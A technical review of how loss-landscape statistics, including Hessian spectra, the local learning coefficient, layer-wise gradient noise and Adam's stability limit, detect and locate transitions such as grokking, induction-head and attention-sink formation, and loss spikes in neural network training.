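Howe also reports a successful forecast of a different transition, the appearance of induction. In 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, previous-token heads formed a median of 975 steps before induction appeared. Their formation also ranked the runs almost perfectly by when induction would appear, with a correlation of 0.977. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The commutator defect gives long warning, but there is no comparable evidence that it ranks runs correctly.

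By Howe's standard, no curvature statistic yet gives a reliable warning of grokking:

| Indicator | Lead time | False alarms | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss oscillations | Measured in the first 400 steps; no date for grokking | No rate given | Howe uses them as a baseline |
| Largest and smallest eigenvalues | None shown; they change at slingshots | Slingshots also occur in runs that never grok | Harwani finds that low sharpness doesn't imply grokking |
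| Relative flatness | About zero | No rate given | Harwani disputes its causal role |
| Commutator defect | 200 to 112,000 steps | Grows past tenfold in two operations that never grok | Three kinds of task, one author |
| Update-spectrum gap | Shrinks before grokking; no tested alarm rule | 1 of 24 runs without weight decay, which grokked late | Several kinds of task, one author |
| Howe's label-free spectral statistic | 34,200 steps at first | Alarms on new runs that never grokked | Failed Howe's own confirmation |

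## Does the Hessian find the stages that the local learning coefficient finds?

Weight scale complicates curvature measurements during grokking but doesn't affect the local learning coefficient (LLC). Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide training into stages and reported that Hessian statistics missed most of the boundaries between stages.

### Volume instead of curvature

Take a local minimum of the loss, and let V(t) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most t. As the tolerance t approaches zero, this volume shrinks approximately as

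V(t) ≈ c · t^λ

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. A low value means that many nearby parameters have almost the same loss.

For the loss x², with an unused parameter y and both parameters between −1 and 1, the low-loss region is a strip 2√t wide and 2 long. Its area is 4t^½, so the LLC is ½. For x² + y⁴, the region also narrows in y, and its area is about 3.5t^¾, so the LLC is ¾. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first area 100-fold and the second 1,000-fold. Yet the two losses have the same Hessian at the minimum, with eigenvalues 2 and 0:

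| Loss | Sharpness | Trace | Rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| x² + y⁴ | 2 | 2 | 1 | ¾ |
| x² + y² | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 100x² + y² | 200 | 202 | 2 | 1 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

The Hessian has the same rank for the first two losses because the second derivative of y⁴ is zero at y = 0, just as it is for an unused parameter. Trace and sharpness mostly reflect the steepest directions. If the loss 100x² + 0.01y² stops depending on y, the trace falls by 0.01% and the sharpness doesn't change, but the LLC halves. The LLC doesn't depend on how steep a quadratic direction is. In the two-parameter network, it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (4, ¼), although the sharpness differs.

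Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that the Hessian's rank at a local minimum is at most twice the local learning coefficient (LLC). They changed coordinates so that the loss splits into one square for each nonzero eigenvalue and a remainder with only higher-order terms. Each square contributes ½ to the LLC, and the remainder can only add to the total. The LLC can therefore change while the rank stays the same. For example, x² + y⁴ and x², as functions of x and y, both have Hessian rank 1 at the origin, but their LLCs are ¾ and ½.

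### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume V(t) directly in a network with millions of parameters. Hoogland and colleagues instead used a sampler called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics:

1. Start from the checkpoint's parameters w*.
2. Take a small step down the gradient of a mini-batch, add a pull back towards w*, and add random noise.
3. Repeat many times and average the loss along the way.
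4. Subtract the loss at w* from this average and multiply the difference by κ.

The constant κ sets how strongly the sampler is biased toward low loss. It is the number of training examples n times an "inverse temperature", whose theoretically recommended value is 1/log n. Without the pull, the sampler would spend time at each point in proportion to exp(−κ × loss). The average of the loss ½cx² would then be 1/(2κ) for any curvature c > 0. Multiplying by κ gives that direction a contribution of ½ to the estimate. A direction with loss y⁴ would contribute ¼, and a flat one would contribute 0. These values equal the directions' exact contributions to the LLC.

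The pull changes this result. If its strength is γ, a quadratic direction with curvature c contributes

½ · c / (c + γ/κ)

A direction therefore counts almost fully if its curvature is well above γ/κ, and hardly at all if it is well below. The sum over all directions is half of "MacKay's effective dimension", a soft count of Hessian eigenvalues. At a minimum of the loss, this count never exceeds the Hessian's rank, as Muta and Imaizumi note. So where the loss is close to quadratic, the full Hessian spectrum is enough to calculate the estimate.

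The estimate can also depend on curvature, although the LLC itself doesn't. Hoogland and colleagues list the same coefficient, 0.01, for the loss gradient and the pull in their regression runs, so γ/κ is about 1. With that ratio and a quadratic approximation of the loss, the estimate for the two-parameter network would be 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.47 at (4, ¼). A general rise in sharpness caused by the optimizer could therefore raise the estimate.

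The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. Directions of negative curvature lower the estimate, and if their curvature exceeds γ/κ in magnitude, the sampler moves downhill, away from the checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by making the pull toward the checkpoint strong enough. They cite earlier work that also found sensible values away from minima, but they call the reason for these results an open problem.

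Sampling at every checkpoint takes far more computation than the formula suggests:

| | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.4 million | 51,717 |
| Independent chains | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000, with the first 1,000 discarded |
| Sequences per batch | 100 | 1,024 |
| Estimation for one training run | about 200 GPU-hours | up to 72 CPU-hours |
| Training | about 6 GPU-hours | 1 to 5 TPU-hours |

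Estimating the LLC throughout the language model's training took over 30 times as long as training it. For further runs, estimates with fewer chains took about 2 TPU-hours per run, slightly more than training. In the regression setting, estimating the LLC took 50,000 gradients per checkpoint, compared with about 200 for estimating the Hessian trace with 100 random probes. LLC estimation scales better than computing the full Hessian, as Hoogland and colleagues say, but trace and sharpness don't require the full Hessian either.

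### Stages in a regression transformer

The idea of dividing training at plateaus in the LLC comes from Bayesian statistics. With n examples, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + LLC × log n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 20, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. The first is preferred up to about 9,100 examples, and the second above that. By analogy, Hoogland and colleagues expected a network in training to pause near one solution before moving to another. The analogy is loose, because the formula describes what happens as the dataset grows, not as training continues.

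They tested it on a two-layer transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each sequence has its own hidden rule, a list of four random coefficients. The model sees up to eight inputs with noisy outputs and has to predict each output from the pairs before it. Plateaus in the LLC divided its 500,000 training steps into five stages:

| Stage | Steps | What changed in the model |
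|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | It learned to predict values near zero, the best guess without using the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | It became worse at regression on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the final normalization layer fell to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | The loss of normalization weights spread to earlier layers |
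| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | No significant change found |

The estimated LLC fell during LR3 and LR4, and the vanishing normalization weights may explain part of the fall. When a normalization weight is zero, the signal it scales disappears, so many of the weights that multiply that signal no longer matter. For example, removing one dimension that feeds a matrix with 64 outputs frees 64 parameters, which lowers the LLC by 32 if each had contributed ½. The argument strictly requires weights of exactly zero, and Hoogland and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the vanishing weights caused the fall.

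They compared the LLC with the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, computed with PyHessian on 1,024 samples. The Hessian statistics showed only one of the four boundaries. The trace and eigenvalues rose with the LLC early in LR2, but began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. The curvature and the LLC both fell in the first part of LR3. The curvature then began to rise at about step 120,000, close to the boundary at 126,000.

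### Did the Hessian miss a transition?

The LLC finds all four boundaries automatically because it was used to define them. A fairer test would determine separately when the model changes, then count how many of those changes each statistic detects.

By that standard, the turn in the Hessian at step 20,000 looks less like an error. At about step 23,000, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in a sequence, though it kept improving on the early ones. Its predictions for extremely large inputs also began to get worse. Around the middle of LR2, several normalization layers started to lose weights. The LLC has no boundary there, so the Hessian may have marked a real change that the LLC missed. The match could also be a coincidence, since Hoogland and colleagues tracked many measures.

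The loss curve also clearly shows two of the boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000. The local learning coefficient (LLC) therefore adds at most two more, and the later of these begins a stage with no known change in the model.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because it rose until step 250,000 and then fell. A rising learning rate can lower sharpness, which might explain part of the fall after step 20,000, but not the rise after step 120,000. The learning rate peaked well inside LR4, so its change of direction didn't directly create an LLC boundary. The language model had a constant learning rate, which makes its stages easier to interpret.

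Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marked a boundary wherever the slope reached zero or had a minimum close enough to zero (a near-plateau). The number of boundaries therefore also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for near-plateaus. Computing the slope against the step itself doesn't move the peaks and troughs of a given smoothed curve, but it can move or remove near-plateaus.

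The regression model went through the same five stages with all five random seeds. All five language-model runs went through the first four stages, though in three of them the last stage split in two. The plateaus are therefore not just sampling noise, but their reproducibility doesn't show that each one marks a transition.

### The trace does better in other models

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), by a group that overlaps with Hoogland's, repeated the comparison in the two-layer language model. The Hessian trace showed the end of the first stage, when the model had learned common pairs of tokens, and the boundary between forming previous-token heads and forming induction heads. It did not show the boundary between learning common phrases and forming previous-token heads. After the induction heads formed, the LLC mostly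 stopped rising, but the trace kept rising.

The trace was noisier than the LLC but depended less on the estimator's settings. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC estimate uses gradients at many nearby points, so the two methods are unlikely to share errors and their agreement is informative.

The same study tried to measure the Hessian's rank by counting eigenvalues above a threshold. It approximated this count as the trace of a polynomial of the Hessian, which random probes can estimate. One version used a fixed threshold of 500, and another used 7% of the largest eigenvalue's magnitude. The two curves differed, neither showed the stages clearly, and the study calls the result inconclusive. The thresholds may have been too high. The fixed version treated an eigenvalue of 499 as zero, although the largest reached about 5,000. It therefore counted very steep directions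 and couldn't show whether the number of flat ones changed.

The stable rank needs no threshold. It is usually defined as the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the square of the largest. But *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) points out that the stable rank equals the rank only if all nonzero eigenvalues have the same size. A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 and a thousand eigenvalues of 1 has rank 1,001 but a stable rank of 1.1. The stable rank is therefore a poor substitute for the rank in networks whose Hessians have a few large outlier eigenvalues.

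Grokking gives the strongest evidence that the Hessian trace can detect a transition without the LLC. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks with squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The LLC and the trace both peaked before the networks generalized, then fell together until accuracy levelled off. After that, the LLC kept falling while the trace rose. The LLC therefore added little information beyond the trace during the transition. The late rise in the trace was a false sign of another transition, since the classifier was no longer changing.

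Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall in the LLC as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler generalizing one. Their formulas alone don't predict this fall. For a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, they put the LLC between about 2,800 and 27,000 for the memorizing solution and at about 81,000 for a typical generalizing solution. These values aren't directly comparable, because they treat the first layer as fixed when calculating the memorizing value. The formula for the generalizing solution would also give a lower value if the trained network used few distinct neurons.

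### How reliable are the estimates?

For some deep linear networks, the LLC's exact value is known and sampling can recover it. For other networks, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) warns that estimates may be systematically biased and that they change with the sampler's temperature. In its experiments, the theoretically justified temperature gave unstable estimates. Its estimates for the Pythia language models, which have millions to billions of parameters, were only in the hundreds. If these models are close to quadratic in even a few thousand directions, their true LLCs must be higher. A soft count with a high threshold would give such low values.

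*From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers, reports that the standard sampler can give plausible but wrong values without obvious warning. A version that rescales each parameter's step, as Adam does, gave more consistent curves over a wider range of step sizes, and when its steps were too large, it failed outright instead of returning a wrong number. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses this kind of sampler to study stages in reinforcement learning.

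Cullen and colleagues keep the settings fixed and interpret only relative changes. That is sensible for finding transitions, but fixed settings don't remove the effect of curvature. If sharpness rises during training, more directions exceed the same threshold.

### Near-zero eigenvalues and symmetries

The choice of threshold matters so much because most Hessian eigenvalues are small but not exactly zero. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) traces many of them to symmetries that the network almost has.

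In a linear network, each independent way of inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers gives a flat direction at a minimum. Kühn and Rosenow's example has 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, which gives 460 parameters. Its Hessian has 400 eigenvalues that are exactly zero and 60 that are nonzero.

They then gradually changed the linear neurons into ReLU neurons by raising a parameter s from 0 (linear) to 1 (ReLU). Most of the zero eigenvalues grew in proportion to s². Only 20 stayed at zero, one for each hidden neuron, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number still doesn't change the output. Three others grew into outliers. The final network had 63 large eigenvalues, 377 small ones and 20 zeros.

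The exact rank therefore jumps from 60 to 440 as soon as the neurons are even slightly nonlinear. If the loss is quadratic in all of these directions, the exact LLC jumps from 30 to 220. A sampling estimate would change gradually as more eigenvalues approached the threshold γ/κ. The estimate's finite resolution is an advantage for networks like this one, because the exact value is very sensitive to directions that barely affect the loss.

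Kühn and Rosenow found a similar split in a trained ReLU image classifier with 410,880 parameters. They first rescaled the images so that 100 input directions varied equally and the rest varied much less. A linear network with the same weights would then have about 900 directions of substantial curvature. The ReLU network's Hessian eigenvectors with the 900 largest eigenvalues lay mostly outside the linear network's flat directions, while those with smaller eigenvalues lay almost entirely within them. Without the rescaling, the boundary between the two groups was less sharp.

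These symmetries come from the architecture, so they exist throughout training and don't mark a transition. Flat directions that appear when weights vanish, as in LR3 and LR4, are more likely to mark one. But counting near-zero Hessian eigenvalues during training can make the two kinds of flat direction hard to tell apart, because a symmetry guarantees a zero eigenvalue only where the gradient is zero. In the two-parameter network, the direction perpendicular to the path from the saddle to the minimum is a symmetry direction. The curvature along it is 0.99 at a = b = 0.1 and zero at the minimum, although the symmetry is the same at both points.

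The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian avoids this problem because it is zero along such a symmetry direction everywhere. A soft count of its eigenvalues, with the same threshold as the LLC sampler, would be a much stronger alternative to the LLC than the trace or sharpness.

The regression transformer is small enough to test this without approximation. Its full Hessian would take up about 11 GB, so one could compute every eigenvalue at each of the 190 saved checkpoints. If the soft count had the same plateaus as the LLC, second derivatives would be enough to find the stages. Otherwise, the difference between the two would show how much the LLC estimate depends on higher-order structure in the loss.

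## Can layer-by-layer statistics show where in a transformer a transition happens?

A statistic computed over a whole network can miss a transition that involves only a few attention heads. Suppose the squared gradient norm is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and a transition triples one head's contribution. The squared norm rises by 2%, and the norm by about 1%. Ordinary variation between mini-batches would hide this change, but a separate curve for the affected head would show its contribution tripling.

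### Splitting the statistics

Researchers divide the parameters into blocks, such as one layer's feed-forward weights or one attention head's weights, and track each block's statistics separately during training. A block's gradient norm is the length of its part of the gradient, and its noise scale is the ratio of variance to squared mean gradient for that part.

The layers' squared gradient norms add up to the whole network's squared gradient norm, and their gradient variances add up to the whole network's variance. The whole network's noise scale is therefore an average of the layers' noise scales, weighted by their squared gradient norms. In the example above, if the variance stays constant, the affected head's noise scale falls by two-thirds and the whole network's falls by 2%.

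Curvature is harder to split. A block Hessian contains only the second derivatives for pairs of parameters in the same block. It leaves out the cross-layer terms, which describe how a change in one layer alters the slopes in another. If a and b in the two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)² are separate layers, their block Hessians are the single numbers b² and a²:

| a = b | Block curvatures | Eigenvalues of the full Hessian |
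|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.99 and −0.97 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |

The blocks don't show the negative curvature at the saddle, which is the best sign that a network is on this kind of plateau. They also don't show the flat direction at the minimum. If a block has a negative eigenvalue, the full Hessian has one too, but the full Hessian can have one when no block does.

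A layer's statistics can also change because another layer has changed. With a fixed at 0.1, raising b from 0.1 to 0.3 almost triples the slope in a and hardly affects the slope in b. The gradient norm therefore jumps in a's layer, even though only b has changed. Plotting how far each layer's weights have moved would help to avoid attributing the change to the wrong layer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, justify using block Hessians on the grounds that entries within blocks are often much larger than those between them. They confirmed this in a small classifier with eight hidden neurons, where the pattern appeared by 1% of training and persisted. In such a classifier, the terms linking two neurons contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the right answer, so they shrink as the network becomes confident. This argument is weaker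 for language models, because most text has several plausible next tokens. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) says that transformers have a Hessian structure similar to that of simple feed-forward networks, but notes that nobody on the project had checked this for convolutional networks.

### Curvature by type of block

Zhang and colleagues set out to explain why SGD trains convolutional networks about as well as Adam does but trains transformers much worse. The full Hessian spectra of the two kinds of network looked alike throughout training, but the spectra of individual blocks differed from one another far more in transformers. At initialization, the average distance between two blocks' spectra, on the scale they used, was about 0.1 in convolutional networks, 53 in the language model BERT and 83 in GPT-2.

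These differences exist before training, so they come from the architecture. They tend to shrink with training. The distance was only 19 for a pre-trained GPT-2 at the start of fine-tuning, though on different data. The full measurement takes about as long as a training run, but Zhang and colleagues found a simplified version that takes negligible time and still detects the differences.

*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) ranks the types of block in GPT-2 and LLaMA models:

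| Type of block | What it does | Average sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Turn tokens into vectors | Lowest, by far |
| Query and key weights | Determine where a head attends | Second lowest |
| Feed-forward weights | Process each position separately | Middle |
| Value and output weights | Determine what a head passes on | Second highest |
| Normalization weights | Rescale signals between layers | Highest, by far |

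The ranking of block types emerged within the first 1,000 of 50,000 steps and then persisted. Block types differed much more clearly than early and late layers, whose differences followed no consistent pattern. Raising the learning rates of the four flatter types by factors of 4 to 10 made training almost twice as fast. Doubling the rate for normalization weights slightly raised the final loss.

Here, unlike elsewhere, "sharpness" means the trace of the Fisher matrix for each type of block, divided by the number of parameters, so it measures average curvature. Like the gradient norm, it depends on the scale of the weights. The normalization weights shrank during training, which could raise their measured curvature without any change in what the network computes.

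The order stays the same for 98% of training, so it can't show when a later transition happens, but it does suggest where a global measure is likely to be insensitive. To form an induction head, a network must change where its heads attend. This depends on the query and key weights, which are among the flattest in the network. A useful layer statistic would compare each block's values with its own earlier values rather than with those of other block types.

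### Noise scales from normalization layers

Gray and colleagues measured noise scales layer by layer in a transformer with 111 million parameters. The normalization layers' noise scale closely tracked the total, although their gradients were much smaller than those of other layers. The attention layers' noise scale tracked it about equally well. Gray and colleagues used the normalization layers' noise scale to schedule increases in batch size, which cut training time by 18%.

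This shortcut works because noise scales in different layers rise and fall together. A layer's noise scale can show where a transition happened only if it departs from this shared pattern. A brief departure would barely affect the correlation Gray and colleagues found, because they compared smoothed curves over a whole run, during which every layer's noise scale changed greatly. The ratio of a layer's noise scale to the total is therefore more useful for locating transitions than the layer's noise scale alone.

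The evidence for the shortcut in larger models is limited. Gray and colleagues also trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the normalization layers again predicted the total. They later found a bug that had made the per-example gradient norms too small by a constant factor. They lacked the resources to repeat the run, so they rescaled the results to match the standard two-batch method. The run therefore supports the shape of the curve but can't independently confirm its level.

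No later study appears to have tested the shortcut directly. Aach and colleagues and Merrill and colleagues both measured the noise scale over whole models. Other work shows that the layers differ, without settling whether their noise scales move together:

- Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MoLS*, found large differences in gradient signal-to-noise ratio between types of block after 1% of training. The ratio was often low in the embeddings, partly because a token's embedding gets a gradient only when the token occurs. They left out normalization layers.
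- Hao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Adaptive Layerwise Learning Rates*, found that gradient noise varied widely even between layers of the same type, and shifted during training. They measured the size of the noise, not its ratio to the mean gradient.
- *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) reports much more gradient variance in the last layer than in any other, in models with 125 million and 350 million parameters. The last layer may therefore dominate the total variance and hide changes elsewhere.

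The shortcut is reasonable for choosing a batch size in models like those Gray and colleagues tested, but it is poorly suited to finding a change in a particular head because it leaves out the weights most likely to change.

### When induction heads and attention sinks form

A good test of layer statistics needs transitions whose time and place researchers can establish from attention patterns, such as the formation of induction heads or attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. In trained language models, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, and that token is called an attention sink.

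*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) dated both events in three open language models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all their parameters for every token, while OLMoE uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion. Xu gave the models random tokens containing a repeated pair and divided each head's attention to the relevant token by its attention elsewhere. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if this ratio was at least 50, and as a sink head if its ratio for the first token was at least 30 and higher than for any other pattern tested.

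| Model | First checkpoint with three induction heads | First checkpoint where half of all heads are sink heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 419 billion |

These dates are upper limits, because Xu examined at most ten checkpoints per model. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads could have formed at any time before that. In a separate check of Pythia, Xu found a head with a ratio of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. This agrees with Aoyama and Wilcox, who placed the transition at around 2 billion tokens in smaller Pythia models.

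The order of the two events is more certain than the gap between them. In OLMo, only 7% of heads were sink heads at 117 billion tokens, compared with 70% at the next checkpoint Xu examined, so the sink milestone came at least five times later than the induction milestone. OLMoE's sink heads increased more gradually but also reached the 50% mark at least five times later. Each model comes from a single training run, so the timings could differ with another random seed.

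The two events also differ in location. In OLMo, every sink head at 117 billion tokens was in layers 3 to 5, counting from 0. By 264 billion tokens, every layer from 2 upwards had sink heads. No sink heads appeared in layers 0 or 1 at any checkpoint in any of the three models.

The induction circuit is harder to locate because its heads change during training. Only about a third of the heads in the first or final circuit were in both. Even a perfect record of attention patterns would miss part of the circuit, because a head can contribute without having the attention pattern of an induction head. One OLMoE head attended to earlier copies of the current token but never to the token after them. Disabling it still lowered accuracy on the induction task by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

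### Does any statistic locate either event?

The studies of block curvature and layer noise described above make localization plausible, but they did not compare their curves with when a known circuit formed. Xu made this comparison using the participation ratio of each head's output, an effective count of the directions in which that output varies between inputs.

In Pythia's strongest induction head, the participation ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, but the head still didn't show the induction pattern at 1.1 billion tokens. In all ten final induction heads that Xu sampled across the three models, the ratio was elevated by the time the pattern first appeared.

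But it also rose in heads that later became sink heads, and some heads in the first two layers had high values but belonged to neither group. It can therefore show that a head is specializing, but not what the head is learning. Xu chose the ten heads because they ended up in the circuit, so this evidence can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The participation ratio describes activations, not gradients or curvature. Xu also examined the spectra of each head's output weights, which can be computed without test data. At the final checkpoint, these spectra were only weakly related to how strongly a head showed the induction pattern, with correlations of at most 0.29 in absolute value.

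### LLCs for single heads

The best-developed method for following individual heads is a restricted version of the local learning coefficient (LLC). *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* estimates it for one head at a time by letting the sampler change only that head's weights.

Restricting the LLC loses some information about how parts of the network interact, just as a block Hessian does. At a = b = 1 in the two-parameter network, the coefficient is ½ for a alone, ½ for b alone, and ½ for both together. The separate values add up to 1 because neither includes the valley where changes in a and b offset each other. For the same reason, we can't add the coefficients of individual heads to get the network's total.

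In a two-layer language model, the heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. Clustering the curves by shape separated the heads into the same types as an independent classification based mainly on their attention patterns. This is direct evidence that a loss-landscape statistic can identify which heads take on which role.

The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient when it was measured on ordinary text, but one had a higher coefficient on computer code. Disabling that head hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters the most, which supports the idea that it had partly specialized in code.

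Text generated by a one-layer model contains only simple patterns. On this text, while previous-token heads formed, the coefficients fell in the first-layer heads that predict common token combinations and rose in second-layer heads. A single value for the whole network could have hidden these opposite changes.

The method has not yet been shown to detect transitions while training is under way. The clustering used complete curves, and the head types came from the end of training, which could be misleading in larger models if their heads change roles as Xu found. Because LLC estimates are less certain partway through training, the study relies more on the order of the heads' values than on their exact size. Compute is another obstacle, since sampling a whole network already takes a lot of it. If each head needs as much sampling, following all 256 heads of OLMo 1B would take 256 times as much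 compute.

OLMo's attention sinks would be a good test for statistics that need less computation. The test could measure the gradient norm, noise scale and block Hessian of the query and key weights in every layer, at closely spaced checkpoints between 117 and 264 billion tokens. A statistic that locates the transition should change first in layers 3 to 5 and then in the layers around them. Layers 0 and 1 never form sinks, so they would serve as a control for changes that should affect every layer, such as a change in the learning rate. Since later layers can alter the gradients of earlier ones, the test should include a second run in which the query and key weights of layers 3 to 5 stay fixed. If the other layers still change in that run, updates to those weights can't be the cause.

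## How can a real transition be told from a loss spike or a sharpness oscillation?

A sudden change in one layer's gradient norm, or in the whole network's curvature, can mean that a circuit is forming or that the optimizer has become unstable. Most large language models are trained with Adam or AdamW, whose stability depends on past gradients as well as on curvature. Adam can therefore become unstable and cause a loss spike even when the curvature has not changed.

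### Adam's stability limit

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g (the first moment) and a running average v of its square (the second moment):

m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v → β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Each step subtracts ηm/(√v + ε) from the parameter, where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, m averages over roughly the last 10 gradients. With the default β₂ of 0.999, v averages over roughly the last 1,000, but language models commonly use 0.95, which shortens this to about 20. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters mainly early in training.

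To find the stability limit, suppose that v stays fixed for a while. Dividing by √v then only rescales each parameter. Let x be the displacement along an eigenvector of the rescaled Hessian, with curvature λ. The gradient there is λx, and writing the old average m in terms of the previous step gives

next x = (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)λ)x − β₁(previous x)

At the limit, x jumps back and forth between two opposite values, so the previous and next values are both −x. Substituting them gives

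λ = (2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

With β₁ = 0.9, Adam's limit on the preconditioned sharpness is 38/η, compared with 2/η for plain gradient descent. It is 19 times higher because averaging gradients that alternate in sign shrinks them to 1/19 of their size. Kalra and colleagues show that weight decay of strength γ lowers the gradient descent limit from 2/η to 2/η − γ. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, this is a reduction of 0.005%.

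*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the 38/η limit still holds when v changes. In full-batch training of image classifiers, the preconditioned sharpness rose to about 38/η and stayed there, except at extremely small learning rates. With mini-batches it settled lower, especially with small batches, so a value below 38/η doesn't prove that mini-batch training is stable.

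Adam doesn't limit raw sharpness the way plain gradient descent does. When an instability produces large gradients, v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, grows and the steps shrink. In one network, this was enough to restore stability at a small learning rate, and the raw sharpness kept rising. At a larger learning rate, the network instead moved to a region where the raw sharpness was also lower. The optimizer can therefore cause both a long rise and a sudden fall in raw sharpness.

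### Crossing the limit without a change in the Hessian

The preconditioned sharpness rises if the Hessian's eigenvalues grow, but also if v shrinks. When gradients become very small, v shrinks to β₂ times its previous value at each step. √v then halves in about 1,400 steps with β₂ = 0.999, or 27 steps with β₂ = 0.95, and each halving doubles the preconditioned sharpness.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, showed this on the loss ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but Adam produced spikes at much lower rates. Each spike began when η/√v reached about 38, as the formula predicts.

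In a run with β₂ = 0.99, the curvature crossed the limit at step 782. The gradient then began to grow, but it was still too small to outweigh the older gradients in v, so v kept falling until step 845. At that rate of decay, the curvature would have been about 37% above the limit by then. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v responded to the growing gradient at once, and the loss oscillated without a large spike.

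*Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2026) instead attributes spikes to the landscape itself becoming sharper as the loss falls. Both causes could act in the same network. Plotting the raw and preconditioned sharpness together helps to separate them, because a rise in only the preconditioned value suggests that v is the cause.

### Why the top eigenvalue gives false alarms

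Crossing the limit doesn't immediately raise the loss. For example, gradient descent can be run on the loss ½(100x² + y²) from x = 0.001 and y = 1, with a learning rate of 0.021. The limit is about 95, so the sharpness of 100 exceeds it from the start, and x grows in magnitude by 10% per step. But y contributes almost all of the loss at first and is shrinking, so the total loss falls for about 33 steps before it rises.

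The loss rises only when the curvature along the gradient, gᵀHg / ‖g‖², where H is the Hessian, exceeds 2/η. In the example, this curvature starts at about 2, far below 2/η, and crosses that limit just as the loss begins to rise.

Bai and colleagues used the same ratio for Adam, replacing H with a Hessian rescaled by v and the momentum. They tested it on networks of increasing size:

- In a small network fitting a sum of two sine waves, the top eigenvalue exceeded the limit at 10 points but only 7 spikes followed. Spikes occurred only when the curvature along the gradient was also too high.
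- In a wider network, the top eigenvalue crossed the limit at step 179. The curvature along the gradient crossed it at step 184, when the loss spiked.
- In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, mini-batch noise caused brief crossings without spikes. Requiring three high values in a row picked out all seven spikes and nothing else.
- In a language model with 187 million parameters, the curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit at the one spike they examined closely.

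Bai and colleagues devised the three-value rule using the same run they tested it on, so the evidence for it is weaker than its perfect score suggests. The rule also uses the value one step ahead, so it can confirm a spike but gives little warning. The exact second-order condition for an Adam step uses the update direction rather than the gradient, as does the directional sharpness of Kalra and colleagues.

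All these formulas assume the loss is close to quadratic over one step. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, found that this assumption often fails. They trained six small networks with many combinations of β₁ and β₂, and saw spikes when v had a long memory compared with m. For a transformer learning modular division with β₁ = 0.9, their fitted boundary implies spikes at any β₂ above about 0.73, which includes all the usual settings. The boundary had a different shape from the one Adam produces on a quadratic loss.

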